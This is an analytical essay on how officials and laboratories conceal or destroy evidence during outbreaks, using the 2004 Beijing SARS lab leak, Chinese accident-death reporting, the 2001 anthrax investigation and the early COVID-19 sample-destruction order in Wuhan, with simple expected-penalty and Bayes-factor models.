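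For more than two weeks, doctors treated the nurse for an ordinary lung infection, then suspected tuberculosis, and then diagnosed severe pneumonia. Her blood tested positive for SARS antibodies on 21 April. The Ministry of Health informed WHO on 22 April, and the authorities sealed the institute on 23 April. They quarantined 747 contacts in Beijing and 115 in Anhui, the student's home province. Walgate's *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* reported that a WHO spokesman in Beijing told a reporter on 26 April that two researchers at the laboratory had apparently caught the virus in separate incidents. A joint team of Chinese and WHO investigators was inside the building by the end of the month, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004).

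In 2003, 49 days passed between the first SARS admission in Beijing and the first realistic count of cases. In 2004, 28 days passed between the student's first symptoms and the day WHO was notified, and for most of that time doctors had the wrong diagnosis for the nurse.

The investigators found that neither researcher had been in the high-security laboratory for live SARS virus that year. Both worked in an ordinary laboratory, which used virus that colleagues had treated with detergents to kill it. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch, and the investigators concluded that some of the virus had probably survived. They also recovered viral genetic material from the student's mother that closely matched a strain in the ordinary laboratory.

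On 1 July the government published its findings and announced the punishments. Zhang (2004) reported in *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that the director of China CDC, Li Liming, and his deputy had resigned, and that the health ministry had removed the head of the virology institute and two other officials. Investigators blamed negligence, faulting the centre for allowing work with SARS material in ordinary laboratories and for failing to report promptly that its researchers were ill.

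The disclosure was incomplete. Investigators found SARS antibodies in two more of the institute's workers, who had fallen ill in early February, over two months before anyone told WHO of an outbreak. The published findings do not establish whether their managers failed to recognise the illness or kept quiet about it. Most of what outsiders know about the laboratory comes from Chinese officials. Liang was deputy director of Beijing's health bureau, and his paper appeared in a journal whose copyright China CDC holds. But the paper blamed one of China CDC's own institutes, so any filtering of the information did not shield the centre.

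### Why an official with no crime to hide still hides

A simple model can explain both outbreaks. Suppose an official learns of bad news and thinks only about keeping their job. Let *R* be the penalty for reporting it, *H* the penalty for hiding it and getting caught, and *c* the chance of getting caught. The official will hide the news if

*R* > *H* × *c*

Suppose reporting an outbreak would do 10 units of damage to an official's career, and being caught hiding it would do 30. If the official thinks there is only a 20% chance of being caught, the expected damage from hiding is 30 × 0.2 = 6. That is less than 10, so the official hides the outbreak. This calculation is the same whether or not anyone committed the suspected wrong.

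Guilt can matter indirectly, by raising the penalty for an honest report. Suppose the penalty is 10 for reporting a natural outbreak, 25 for admitting a laboratory accident, and still 30 for being caught in a cover-up.

| Chance of getting caught | Average cost of hiding | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Hide | Hide |
| 50% | 15 | Report | Hide |
| 90% | 27 | Report | Report |

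An official who expects to get away with hiding an outbreak will do so whether it was natural or caused by an accident. Concealment then has a Bayes factor of 1, so it is not evidence for either origin. It is evidence of an accident only in the middle row, where the risk of exposure is high enough that an official would report a natural outbreak but too low to make them confess to an accident.

Beijing in March 2003 fits the top row. Hitoshi Oshitani, a WHO epidemiologist, told Time that health ministry officials had thought "the disease would be gone in a few weeks". An official who expects an outbreak to fade will think a cover-up is unlikely to be exposed. But by late April 2004, hospitals in Beijing and Anhui had SARS patients, two of whom worked at an institute known for studying the virus. The government probably could not have kept the outbreak secret for long. It may also have become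 more honest because the first cover-up had damaged it so much. With only two outbreaks to compare, it is hard to separate these explanations.

The penalty for reporting could be severe. In the 1990s, poor farmers in Henan province caught HIV by selling blood at unsanitary collection centres, many of which had local government backing. Gao Yaojie, a retired doctor, investigated by visiting people's homes and told the press what she found. Estimates of the number infected range from tens of thousands to more than a million, and Michigan Public (2023) attributes the lack of a full count to state suppression.

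The government refused Gao a passport in 2001, when she wanted to collect an award in the United States. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Henan officials kept her under house arrest for about 20 days in 2007, again to stop her collecting an award. They relented after pressure from abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2007). She moved to New York in 2009.

In the HIV case, unlike in the SARS outbreak, officials had a real wrong to hide, and by 2007 they were also hiding more than their superiors apparently wanted hidden. The national government had begun offering poor patients free HIV treatment in 2003, and that December the premier, Wen Jiabao, shook hands with AIDS patients on state television. A doctor who saw how officials treated Gao would have learned that reporting was dangerous whether or not the news implicated anyone. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning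 colleagues about COVID-19, though he too had no laboratory accident to report.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

The same calculation takes place at every level of a hierarchy. Suppose that a hospital, a city health bureau, a city government and a ministry each pass bad news upwards 70% of the time. The chance that it reaches the national leadership is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Each level is fairly honest, but the leaders hear the news only about a quarter of the time. Even if every level passed it on 90% of the time, the leaders would hear it only about 66% of the time. This calculation assumes that each level decides independently. In practice, an official who knows that the level above dislikes bad news will pass on less of it, and an official who expects a rival to report it will pass on more.

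Wen may have been at the end of such a chain. On 2 April 2003 he chaired a cabinet meeting that heard a health ministry briefing and declared SARS "under effective control". The Institute of Medicine analysis concludes that lower officials deceived the leaders into misjudging the outbreak. It attributes this to the promotion system, in which officials at every level distorted their reports because they feared any mishap would count against them. That would be over-suppression, because the leaders needed the true figures to stop an epidemic in their own capital.

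But the leaders had just dismissed two subordinates, so they also had an interest in seeming to have been deceived. According to the analysis, the health minister presumably told a vice-premier about the disease early in the year, but nobody outside knows what happened next. The state secrets rule and the wish for a quiet legislative session also came from above. The leaders probably did not know how many patients Beijing had, but they had helped make their subordinates unwilling to tell them.

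Jiang's statement mattered because it bypassed the chain. If a second, independent route to the leadership, such as the foreign press, works half the time, the chance that the news arrives by at least one route rises from 24% to 62%.

After 17 April, the leaders sent inspectors to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases, which made hiding them riskier. But they also made reporting riskier by requiring officials to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for SARS in their areas, whatever the state of the local hospitals. In the model, raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 50% raises the expected penalty for hiding cases from 6 to 15. This exceeds the penalty of 10 for reporting them, so the official reports. If the pledge also raises the penalty for reporting to 20, the official goes back to hiding cases. According to the Institute of Medicine analysis, reported cases fell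 after leaders demanded fewer. The dismissals of July 2004 sent a similarly mixed message, since they punished the disease-control officials both for failing to report illness and for the accident itself.

### Testing the model on accident deaths

Epidemics are too rare to show whether career penalties change what Chinese officials report, but workplace and other accidental deaths are frequent. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studies a government programme, begun in 2004, that tied officials' promotions to these deaths. Each province received a "death ceiling" for each category of accident, and exceeding a ceiling hurt its officials' chances of promotion.

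Fisman and Wang's test works because officials cannot precisely control the number of accidental deaths. If a province has a ceiling of 500 deaths and reports accurately, a total of 498 should be about as likely as 502. If officials adjust the figures, many totals should fall just below the ceiling and few just above it. Fisman and Wang found this sharp drop at the ceiling in every category.

They rightly call the break only "suggestive of manipulation", because officials might also have prevented deaths. As December approached and the total neared the ceiling, a governor could have closed mines or halted building work until January, which would produce a similar break with honest figures. This explanation fits a break in every category less well, since traffic is harder to halt than a coal mine, but the totals alone can't rule it out. Officials might also have manipulated the figures without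 leaving any death unrecorded, by moving a late-December death to January or calling an accident a natural disaster.

Realistic targets would not explain the break. If planners set each ceiling close to the number of deaths they expected, totals would cluster on both sides of it. Generous ceilings would leave most provinces below their ceilings but would not produce a sudden drop at that point.

Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. The cities may have become safer, or more officials may have had a reason to understate the deaths.

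*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) offers a way to separate real safety gains from false reporting by comparing reported accidents across sectors before and after a "death cap" entered the safety ratings. Chinese officials compete with one another for promotion, so they have a reason to expose a rival's lies where they can see them. Reported casualties fell by 33.8% and accidents by 29.4%, but the whole decline came from sectors where rival officials could not check the figures. If the cap had mainly made work safer, deaths should have fallen in the easily checked sectors too. The hard-to-check sectors may have had more room to improve, but the result still fits this model of rivalry well, since officials reported fewer deaths where they were less likely to be caught.

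*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) collects 180 exposed cover-ups from Chinese coal mines, which show how officials and mine owners hid accidents or deaths. In 153 cases, someone tried to hide the accident completely, and in the other 27 they admitted the accident but understated the deaths. Chinese rules sort accidents into four classes, partly by the number of dead, and higher authorities investigate the worse ones. In 25 of the 27 cases, the false figure moved the accident down exactly one class. For example, an explosion at the Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 people, but the first report gave 29, one below the number at which the central government would have investigated.

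Local authorities had clearly taken part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups. They were involved more often when more people had died, from 7% of cover-ups of accidents that killed fewer than three people to four of the five cover-ups of accidents that killed 30 or more. The model predicts this pattern if worse accidents do more harm to careers, but investigators probably also look harder for official collusion after a large disaster.

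The collection contains only cover-ups that failed, so it cannot show how often they succeed. Only 27% came to light within two days, and 24 deaths at one mine in Henan stayed hidden for more than three years. Mine owners also paid families to keep quiet. After an accident in Hunan killed three miners in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each victim and held back part of it until the accident had stayed secret for five months. The families said that the men had died of a stomach disease. Hiding accidents has been punishable by prison in China since 2006, but Yang and colleagues found that courts and regulators rarely imposed the penalties for cover-ups, so the punishment an owner could expect if caught was lighter than the law suggests.

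Even so, Wright (2021) argues in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* that coal mining safety almost certainly did improve remarkably. The size of the reported decline supports him. Officially, coal mining killed 3.85 people per million tons of output in 2001 and 0.08 in 2019. For the true rate to have stayed the same, officials would have had to hide about 98% of the deaths in 2019. Even if they hid two-thirds of them, the true rate would still have fallen by about 94%.

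## The 2001 anthrax letters: samples destroyed during an investigation

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five died. While the FBI was looking for the sender, a university in Iowa destroyed its whole collection of anthrax cultures for security reasons. A few months later, a government laboratory threw away an important sample because a scientist had prepared it on the wrong growth medium. There is no sign that either institution was trying to hide anything, but an outsider could easily have suspected a cover-up.

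### Iowa State University's collection

The first victim died in Florida on 5 October. Four days later, news reports said that the anthrax was the Ames strain and that someone had stolen it from a laboratory in Iowa. Reporters from 60 publications converged on Iowa State University, in the town of Ames (O'Rourke, 2001, *The Ames strain*). The theft story was false, but Iowa's governor sent state troopers to guard the university's veterinary laboratories around the clock.

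On 11 October three officials of the veterinary college decided to destroy the collection: dean Norman Cheville, associate dean Donald Reynolds and microbiologist James Roth. They told the Iowa State Daily, in *Officials don't regret destroying their anthrax sample* (2001), that guarding the tubes would have cost $30,000 a month and that the college no longer needed them for research. The college had also had someone ask the FBI whether the cultures mattered to the case. Cheville said the FBI replied that they "weren't important for the ongoing investigation" and that it did not mind if the college destroyed them. Staff steamed the tubes overnight and incinerated them the next day.

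The FBI gave this answer early. It recovered its first anthrax letter on 12 October, the day after the officials made their decision. On 11 October, Democracy Now!'s *FBI announces launch of criminal investigation* (2001) still reported that unnamed sources close to the FBI thought the bacteria might have come from a laboratory in Iowa. Roth recalled that the FBI dismissed the connection several days after the first reports. A month later, *Experts See F.B.I. Missteps Hampering Anthrax Inquiry*, by Broad, Johnston and colleagues, reported that officials and scientists blamed a series of missteps on the bureau's unfamiliarity with anthrax.

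More than 100 tubes were destroyed, the oldest from 1928, although CNN (2001) described the loss as a "single sample". The Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002) explains why the officials thought the tubes worthless to the FBI. None was labeled "Ames Strain", and the strain turned out to come from Texas. A laboratory there had shipped it to the Army in a container with the address of a government laboratory in Ames, and the Army named the strain after the address. Roth also said none of the university's cultures was highly virulent, and Cheville said a national repository already had the genetic material.

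The investigation therefore probably lost very little. But some labels were incomplete or cryptic, and the college did not know at first whether it still had any anthrax, so its officials can hardly have been certain what was in every tube. Roth's assurance is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that bacteria from a 1928 vial were still deadly when a professor revived them in 1978. Nobody can now test the cultures to settle these questions.

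The circumstances suggest that Iowa State's laboratory was innocent, although burning its anthrax two days after news reports linked it to a murder would look guilty to an outsider. The laboratory asked the FBI first, which would have been a great risk if it were guilty, because the FBI might have said no and sent someone to collect the tubes. The case shows that innocent laboratories sometimes destroy samples in the middle of an investigation. It does not show that every safety explanation is honest, including the one China gave for its January 2020 order to destroy or hand over coronavirus samples.

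### How the FBI traced the spores to a flask

Paul Keim, a microbiologist at Northern Arizona University, identified the anthrax as the Ames strain that October (Moughty, 2011, *Paul Keim*). This narrowed the search, since investigators eventually found the strain in only 15 American and three foreign laboratories. But cultures of the same strain are genetically almost identical, so the FBI needed a way to tell one laboratory's stock from another's.

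An Army laboratory technician let spores from the letters grow for longer than usual and noticed by chance that a few colonies differed from the rest in colour, texture and growth. Scientists sequenced the DNA of these variants and found mutations that could explain the differences. Contractors then developed tests for four of the mutations, known as A1, A3, D and E.

Investigators then looked for the same mutations in every known stock of the strain. In February 2002 a grand jury ordered American laboratories to send in two samples of each stock they held. The FBI eventually collected 1,070 samples, some by searching laboratories itself, and was able to test 1,059. Eight contained all four mutations. According to the National Academies, seven of these came from the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland and one from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private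 laboratory that had received material from the Army institute.

Investigators used laboratory records to trace all eight to a flask labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the Army institute, had created it in 1997 for vaccine experiments by pooling more than 30 batches of spores. Most of the material came from another Army site. Microbiologists usually grow a new culture from a single colony, which keeps it genetically uniform. The flask combined many large batches that had not been grown this way, which probably explains why it contained several kinds of mutant.

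The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that the flask was the source of the mailed spores and that Ivins, acting alone, had sent the letters. It also cited his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory before each mailing and his history of posting packages under false names. Ivins took an overdose and died on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

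### The February and April samples

Ivins himself had to supply samples from the flask. On 27 February 2002, he and a technician prepared samples of four stocks, including RMR-1029, each in duplicate. They used homemade slants (tubes of growth medium set at an angle), although the instructions called for a commercial brand. The repository rejected the samples for this reason, and staff destroyed them. But Keim's laboratory had received the duplicates and kept them.

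Ivins submitted new samples on 10 April, and the repository accepted them. The April sample of RMR-1029 had none of the four mutations, although the flask itself had all of them. In late 2006 the FBI retrieved the February duplicate from Keim, and it too had all four.

The New York Sun's *FBI Destroyed Unique Anthrax Strain* overstated the loss when it reported that the FBI had destroyed the anthrax that would later lead it to Ivins. In March 2002 no existing test could have identified the February sample, and the flask stayed in Ivins's laboratory until the FBI secured it in 2004. But without Keim's duplicate, nobody could have shown that Ivins had once handed over a matching sample.

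The duplicate also complicates the prosecutors' theory. If Ivins was guilty, it is odd that he first gave investigators a correctly labelled sample of the murder weapon. The Department of Justice answered that in February he still believed his spores contained no variants. In January he had given the FBI sketches and photographs meant to show that the mailed spores resembled another researcher's cultures rather than his own. If he learned before April that his flask contained variants, he would have had a reason to send a different sample.

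The evidence on when Ivins found out is weak. In 2005 he said that an FBI agent had told him some months to a year before, but the agent denied it. In notes investigators recovered from his rubbish in 2008, he wrote that he was 90% certain a colleague had told him before April 2002. The prosecutors wrote only that "if" he had learned of it between the two submissions, that would explain the misleading sample.

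### Innocent explanations for the April sample

Ivins might have followed the instructions and been unlucky, since the mutants were a small minority of the spores. To check this, the FBI had 30 new samples taken from the flask according to the instructions. The Department of Justice at first reported that every one of them had at least three of the mutations, and concluded that a properly prepared sample "could not miss all four". The figures were wrong. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences' research arm, gives the following results:

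| Mutations detected | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Four | 16 |
| Three | 8 |
| Two | 5 |
| One | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The department corrected its account in October 2010 but kept its conclusion. The committee worked out how often a sample could miss all four mutations without the experiment being likely to reveal it. If the chance of a miss were 9.5%, the chance of 30 samples in a row without one would be 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 5%. So the true chance is unlikely to be higher than 9.5%. The FBI had also tested the duplicate of the April sample, and it too had none of the mutations. If the two results were independent, the chance of both would be at most about

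0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009, or roughly 1%

That assumption is doubtful, because Ivins prepared both copies on the same day. If he took too few spores for one, he might well have done the same for the other, and the chance of two misses could then be nearer 9.5% than 1%. But 9.5% is an upper limit, and the true chance may be far smaller, so bad luck alone is possible but unlikely.

A better innocent explanation is that Ivins did not follow the protocol. If he grew the sample from a single colony, as microbiologists normally do, he would almost certainly have left the mutants out. He told investigators that he did not have the protocol in April, and pointed to an email of 24 May 2002 in which a colleague sent it to him and others. His use of homemade slants in February also suggests that he either had not seen the protocol or had not read it closely.

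The Department of Justice had two replies. On 27 February an FBI agent noted that Ivins had telephoned and would prepare the samples "per subpoena today", and the agent believed he had faxed the protocol to Ivins. More damagingly, Ivins attended a meeting on 29 March where, according to another agent's notes, his supervisor told the scientists to swipe across the whole plate and "not colony pick". Ivins could not easily claim that nobody had told him, though he might have forgotten or ignored the instruction 12 days later.

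He also suggested that a technician had prepared the April samples. Both of his technicians denied it, and the records show that he delivered the samples himself.

The best evidence that an honest scientist could have made the same mistake comes from another scientist's samples. *Anthrax* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 14 pairs of repository samples in which both samples came from the same stock. Only three pairs gave identical results on all the tests. In one pair, one sample had all four mutations and the other had none, as with Ivins's samples. The scientist who submitted that pair told the GAO that he had not followed the instructions when he took the sample without the mutations, even though an FBI investigator was with him.

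This makes a large difference to how suspicious the April sample looks. Suppose that a scientist who meant to deceive the FBI would certainly send a sample without the mutations, and that an honest one who followed the instructions would do so 1% of the time. The Bayes factor in favour of deception is then 100. But suppose there was also a one-in-three chance that an honest scientist would pick a single colony out of habit. The chance of an honest sample without the mutations rises to

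1/3 + (2/3 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

and the Bayes factor falls to about 3. The one-in-three figure is only an illustration, and the meeting of 29 March is a reason to put it lower for Ivins. A chance of even one in ten would still cut the factor from 100 to about 9.

Even if Ivins deceived the FBI, that would not mean he sent the letters. An innocent man who learned that the spores might have come from his flask would have had good reason to fear for his career and his freedom. The Department of Justice treated the April sample as a sign of a "guilty conscience", but investigators in the same case had already seen that suspicious behaviour can mislead. Steven Hatfill, an earlier suspect, had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax two days before each mailing. The FBI eventually accepted that he had been treating a sinus and bronchial infection, and cleared him because he had never had access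 to the flask.

### How far the science reached

The National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the mailed anthrax came from. The genetic results were "consistent with" the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee called the evidence that the April sample had not come from the flask "strongly suggestive" but weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. It did not assess the rest of the criminal case.

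The GAO later tested whether the mutations could have arisen independently by examining 119 samples from laboratories that had received nothing from Ivins's institute since he created the flask. Mutation D appeared in 6.7% of them, about as often as in samples from laboratories that had received such material, so its presence is weak evidence of where a culture came from. None of the 119 had any of the other three mutations, which makes a coincidental match on all four less likely. The GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

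Both reviews found weaknesses in the repository. The FBI had asked laboratories to choose which samples to submit, although the sender of the letters might work in one of them. The National Research Council thought that FBI agents should have taken the samples themselves. When the FBI searched three of the laboratories, it collected another 308 samples, including 68 from a laboratory that had originally sent three. Some duplicated earlier submissions, but the GAO found that hundreds came from stocks the laboratories should have submitted. Even laboratories with nothing to hide could leave out many samples, since the GAO noted that scientists had interpreted the instructions differently.

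The tests could also miss mutations. In the 30 samples from the flask, the miss rate ranged from zero for E to 43% for A1, and only 16 samples showed all four mutations. Another stock with the same mutations could therefore have gone unnoticed. The GAO looked for such stocks and found 16 more samples with at least a 1% chance of having come from one, but 15 of them were from the two laboratories that had already produced matches. This is fairly good evidence that the FBI did not overlook another possible source among the samples it had. It does not rule out stocks that laboratories never submitted or, as the National Research Council pointed out, had destroyed before the subpoena.

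## COVID-19 in Wuhan: what was destroyed, withheld and released

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, a city of 11 million in central China, began treating patients for a pneumonia they could not identify. The cause was a new coronavirus related to the SARS virus, and nobody has established how it first infected people. By May 2023 countries had reported more than 7 million deaths from the disease, COVID-19, and WHO thinks the true toll is at least 20 million. Chinese officials ordered laboratories to surrender or destroy samples, punished doctors who warned their colleagues, and still refuse to open the records that outside investigators most want.

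### The case for each hypothesis

SARS is a precedent for the market-origin hypothesis. Traders at Wuhan's Huanan market sold live raccoon dogs, foxes and civets, all of which can catch the COVID-19 virus. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by SAGO, an advisory group of outside experts, reviews the evidence about the earliest patients. Of 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019, about a third had a link to the market, and those without a link also tended to live near it. Researchers found the virus in 73 of 923 samples swabbed from the market's surfaces and drains in early 2020. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also had raccoon dog DNA.

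But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and a person could have brought the virus there. An early Chinese case definition may also have skewed the search for patients. It required four clinical signs for a suspected case, or only three if the patient had a link to the market or to someone with similar symptoms.

The laboratory-origin hypothesis starts from the fact that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, is in the same city as the outbreak. For years the institute had held a sample containing RaTG13, a bat virus whose genome is 96.1% identical to the COVID-19 virus's. The COVID-19 virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells. None of its known close relatives has one, and scientists have inserted such sites into other coronaviruses in laboratories.

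However, RaTG13 is too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to be its source, and even more distantly related coronaviruses have evolved furin cleavage sites in nature. US intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence that an accident happened at a Wuhan laboratory, or that any laboratory there had the virus before the pandemic.

The two hypotheses do not cover every possibility. For example, a worker on a wildlife farm might have caught the virus before any animal reached Wuhan, or a researcher might have caught it while collecting samples from bats.

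### Where the assessments stand

SAGO concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it did not say that the first infection had happened at the market. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records needed to assess one. SAGO therefore had a good deal of data on an animal origin but very little on a laboratory accident, so its preference partly depends on what China chose to release. When the report came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO (2025)).

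One author in the group objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth made the same request and resigned. A critic quoted by IPS (2025) said the report added "almost nothing" to what a few independent investigators had already found.

Some virologists are more certain than SAGO. In the University of Sydney's *Covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), researchers who had published an influential early paper on the virus's origins wrote that the virus most likely came from an infected animal at the Huanan market and "was not the result of a lab leak". They described SAGO's conclusions as similar, but SAGO had left open both where the virus emerged and whether it leaked from a lab.

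US intelligence agencies have been divided over the origin of COVID-19 since 2021. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, said that a research-related origin was more likely. It did not publish its report, so SAGO could not review it.

| Body | Latest published position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAGO (2025) | Animal origin best supported, laboratory accident not ruled out | None given |
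| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2023) | Infected animal | Low, in 2021 |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory accident | Low |
| CIA (2025) | Research-related origin | Low |
| One other US agency (2023) | Undecided | |
| Chinese government (2025) | Frozen goods from abroad | None given |

"Low confidence" is a technical term for information that is doubtful, too fragmentary for solid inferences, or from questionable sources, according to Scientific American's opinion article *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions*. The CIA's change of position was therefore small, and outsiders cannot tell what prompted it without seeing the agency's evidence.

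The White House treats the virus's origin as settled in *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025). The paper argues that the virus has a feature not found in nature, although furin cleavage sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses. It also argues that all cases stem from a single introduction into humans, but SAGO cites genetic analyses that found this "highly unlikely" because two slightly different lineages were circulating early on. Those analyses would be more certain if China had released more sequences from early patients.

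In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) says research at the Wuhan institute is "widely viewed" as the source of a leak. Yet in the last published count, more US agencies favoured an animal origin than a leak. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* describes the science as "far less settled" than the release implied. Even U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has sued for records on the laboratory question, wrote in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the accompanying press release went further than the documents appeared to support.

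### What officials could have known

Many of the people who hid information in the first weeks probably had no idea where the virus had come from, so their concealment is about equally likely under either hypothesis (a Bayes factor of about 1), however much harm it did.

The US agencies agreed in 2021 that Chinese officials had not known of the virus before the outbreak. They also thought that Beijing obstructed the global investigation partly because it did not know where an inquiry might lead. If so, much of the early concealment was reflexive. Laboratory staff might have known more than the officials, and the officials might have learned more over time, so later decisions could be more revealing than the first ones.

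### The telephone call of 1 January

Private companies identified the virus before the government announced it. The Chinese news magazine Caixin traced their findings in *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). On 24 December 2019, doctors took fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old deliveryman who worked at the Huanan market and sent it to Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou. By 27 December the company had sequenced most of the virus. It telephoned the result to the hospital instead of sending the usual report. BGI, a much larger company, finished sequencing another patient's sample by 29 December and found a new coronavirus about 80% similar to the SARS virus.

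An employee of one sequencing company told Caixin that an official at the Hubei Provincial Health Commission phoned on 1 January and ordered the company to stop testing samples from the outbreak, destroy those it had, and stop releasing results. According to the employee, the official also told the company to report any future results to the authorities.

The official could have known by then that several patients had a SARS-like virus and that many had links to the market. That was enough to worry a provincial health commission, whether or not a laboratory was involved. The instruction to report future results suggests that the commission wanted to control the information rather than remain ignorant. The account comes from one anonymous employee, but the national order issued two days later makes it more credible.

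The earliest patient samples were valuable because small genetic differences between them could show how the first infections were related. Destroying samples would have done little to hide the virus itself, since every new patient carried it.

### The order of 3 January

On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission issued an order to laboratories nationwide on how to handle samples from the outbreak. U.S. Right to Know obtained the order by suing the US State Department and published it with a machine translation in *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*. The translation is good enough to show what the order required, but not to settle its exact wording.

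The headline describes only half of the instruction, which told laboratories that already held samples either to transfer them to institutions the government had designated or to destroy them "on the spot". Transferring the samples would deprive independent researchers of them, but the state would still have them. But according to Caixin, the order did not name any designated institution, so a nervous laboratory manager who could not find out where to send the samples would have found it safer to destroy them.

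Liu Dengfeng, a Chinese health official, confirmed the order in May 2020 and said it had prevented "biosafety risks". According to Al Arabiya's *China admits that labs destroyed coronavirus samples on safety concerns*, he said the authorities had classed the virus as highly pathogenic, so laboratories that could not store samples safely had to destroy them or hand them to an institution that could.

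This is a reasonable explanation for part of the order. SARS had escaped from an ordinary Beijing laboratory in 2004, and in early January 2020 hospitals and commercial sequencers were handling a close relative of that virus. Iowa State had also destroyed its anthrax for safety reasons.

| Provision of the order | Does biosafety explain it? |
|---|---|
| Transfer earlier samples or destroy them | Yes, for laboratories without safe storage |
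| Send samples to designated institutions for testing, then dispose of them | Partly, though a secure laboratory could have kept them |
| Release no information without authorisation | No |
| Submit results for review before making them public | No, though a review might catch errors |
| Face inspections and severe treatment for disobedience | Yes, but equally useful for enforcing secrecy |

Liu's defence does not apply to the controls on information, because publishing a genome cannot infect anyone. The commission had one innocent reason to want results checked. CapitalBio Medlab, a Beijing company, had wrongly reported that a Wuhan patient had SARS itself, and the result had spread online on 30 December. But a rule against releasing any information without permission goes well beyond correcting mistakes.

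His defence also fits poorly with what a virologist told Caixin. The virologist said officials had told even the Wuhan Institute of Virology that it was not qualified to do the tests and must destroy its samples. The institute had a laboratory built for the world's most dangerous viruses, so a lack of safe storage can hardly have been the reason for that order. The institute still published a description of the new virus later, so it must at least have kept its data or had permission to continue.

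Someone trying to hide a leak would want to destroy the institute's own virus stocks, laboratory notebooks and staff health records. The provisions that U.S. Right to Know describes dealt with samples and findings from the outbreak. Other orders might have covered the institute's files, but this order looks more like an attempt to control the epidemic and what scientists said about it. In 2003, when SARS was spreading from animals, the government had similarly allowed only China CDC to hold the virus. The order was therefore about as likely if the virus came from animals as if it leaked from the institute.

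The effect of destroying the samples is hard to measure. Virginie Courtier-Orgogozo, an evolutionary biologist, told U.S. Right to Know that at least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019 had given samples, but that international researchers had only about 20 genomes from them. Some of the other samples may still exist in government laboratories. American intelligence officials told The New York Times that the destruction had hampered the search for the origin, but warned against overstating the importance of the lost samples.

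### Li Wenliang and the delayed genome

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, was one of several doctors who passed on CapitalBio's result on the evening of 30 December. He meant to warn colleagues to protect themselves, but the messages spread widely. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 five weeks later.

The police could point to a real error in Li's warning, since the patient did not have SARS. But the warning was right in substance. BGI had already found a similar virus, and by 30 December the local disease-control authorities had sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia patients linked to the market. Li's warning was about patients, not the source of their infection, so punishing him served the same purpose whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. The reprimand therefore shows that the authorities were quick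 to silence doctors, but it is not evidence of where the virus came from.

The genome was more directly relevant, since scientists could compare it with the genomes of known bat viruses. On the day of the National Health Commission's order, Zhang Yongzhen, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, received samples by rail from Wuhan Central Hospital. His team identified the virus by 5 January, and Zhang told the commission that it resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. On 11 January his team published the first full genome, 15 days after Vision Medicals had sequenced most of the virus. The commission gave the genome to WHO the next day. The South China Morning Post later reported that the authorities had closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January.

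The delay in releasing the genome is at most very weak evidence of a leak. If officials suspected the Wuhan institute, they would have had an extra reason to hold the genome back while they compared it with the institute's viruses. But they also held back information that had nothing to do with the origin. Wuhan's health commission stopped updating its case numbers for several days. When it resumed on 11 January, it reported 41 cases and repeated that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission. Zhong Nanshan, a leading government adviser, did not confirm until 20 January that people were infecting one another. Officials could not have kept the sequence secret for long in any case, because any country with a patient could sequence the virus for itself.

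The Wuhan institute also drew suspicion to itself on 24 January by publishing the full genome of RaTG13, which it had found in one of its own stored samples. Staff hiding a leak might have preferred to withhold the genome, but the institute had already published part of the sequence in 2016 under another name, so someone might have found the match anyway. The institute explained the sample's history only in a later addendum to its paper, and the delay made an otherwise helpful disclosure look evasive.

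### The missing market animals

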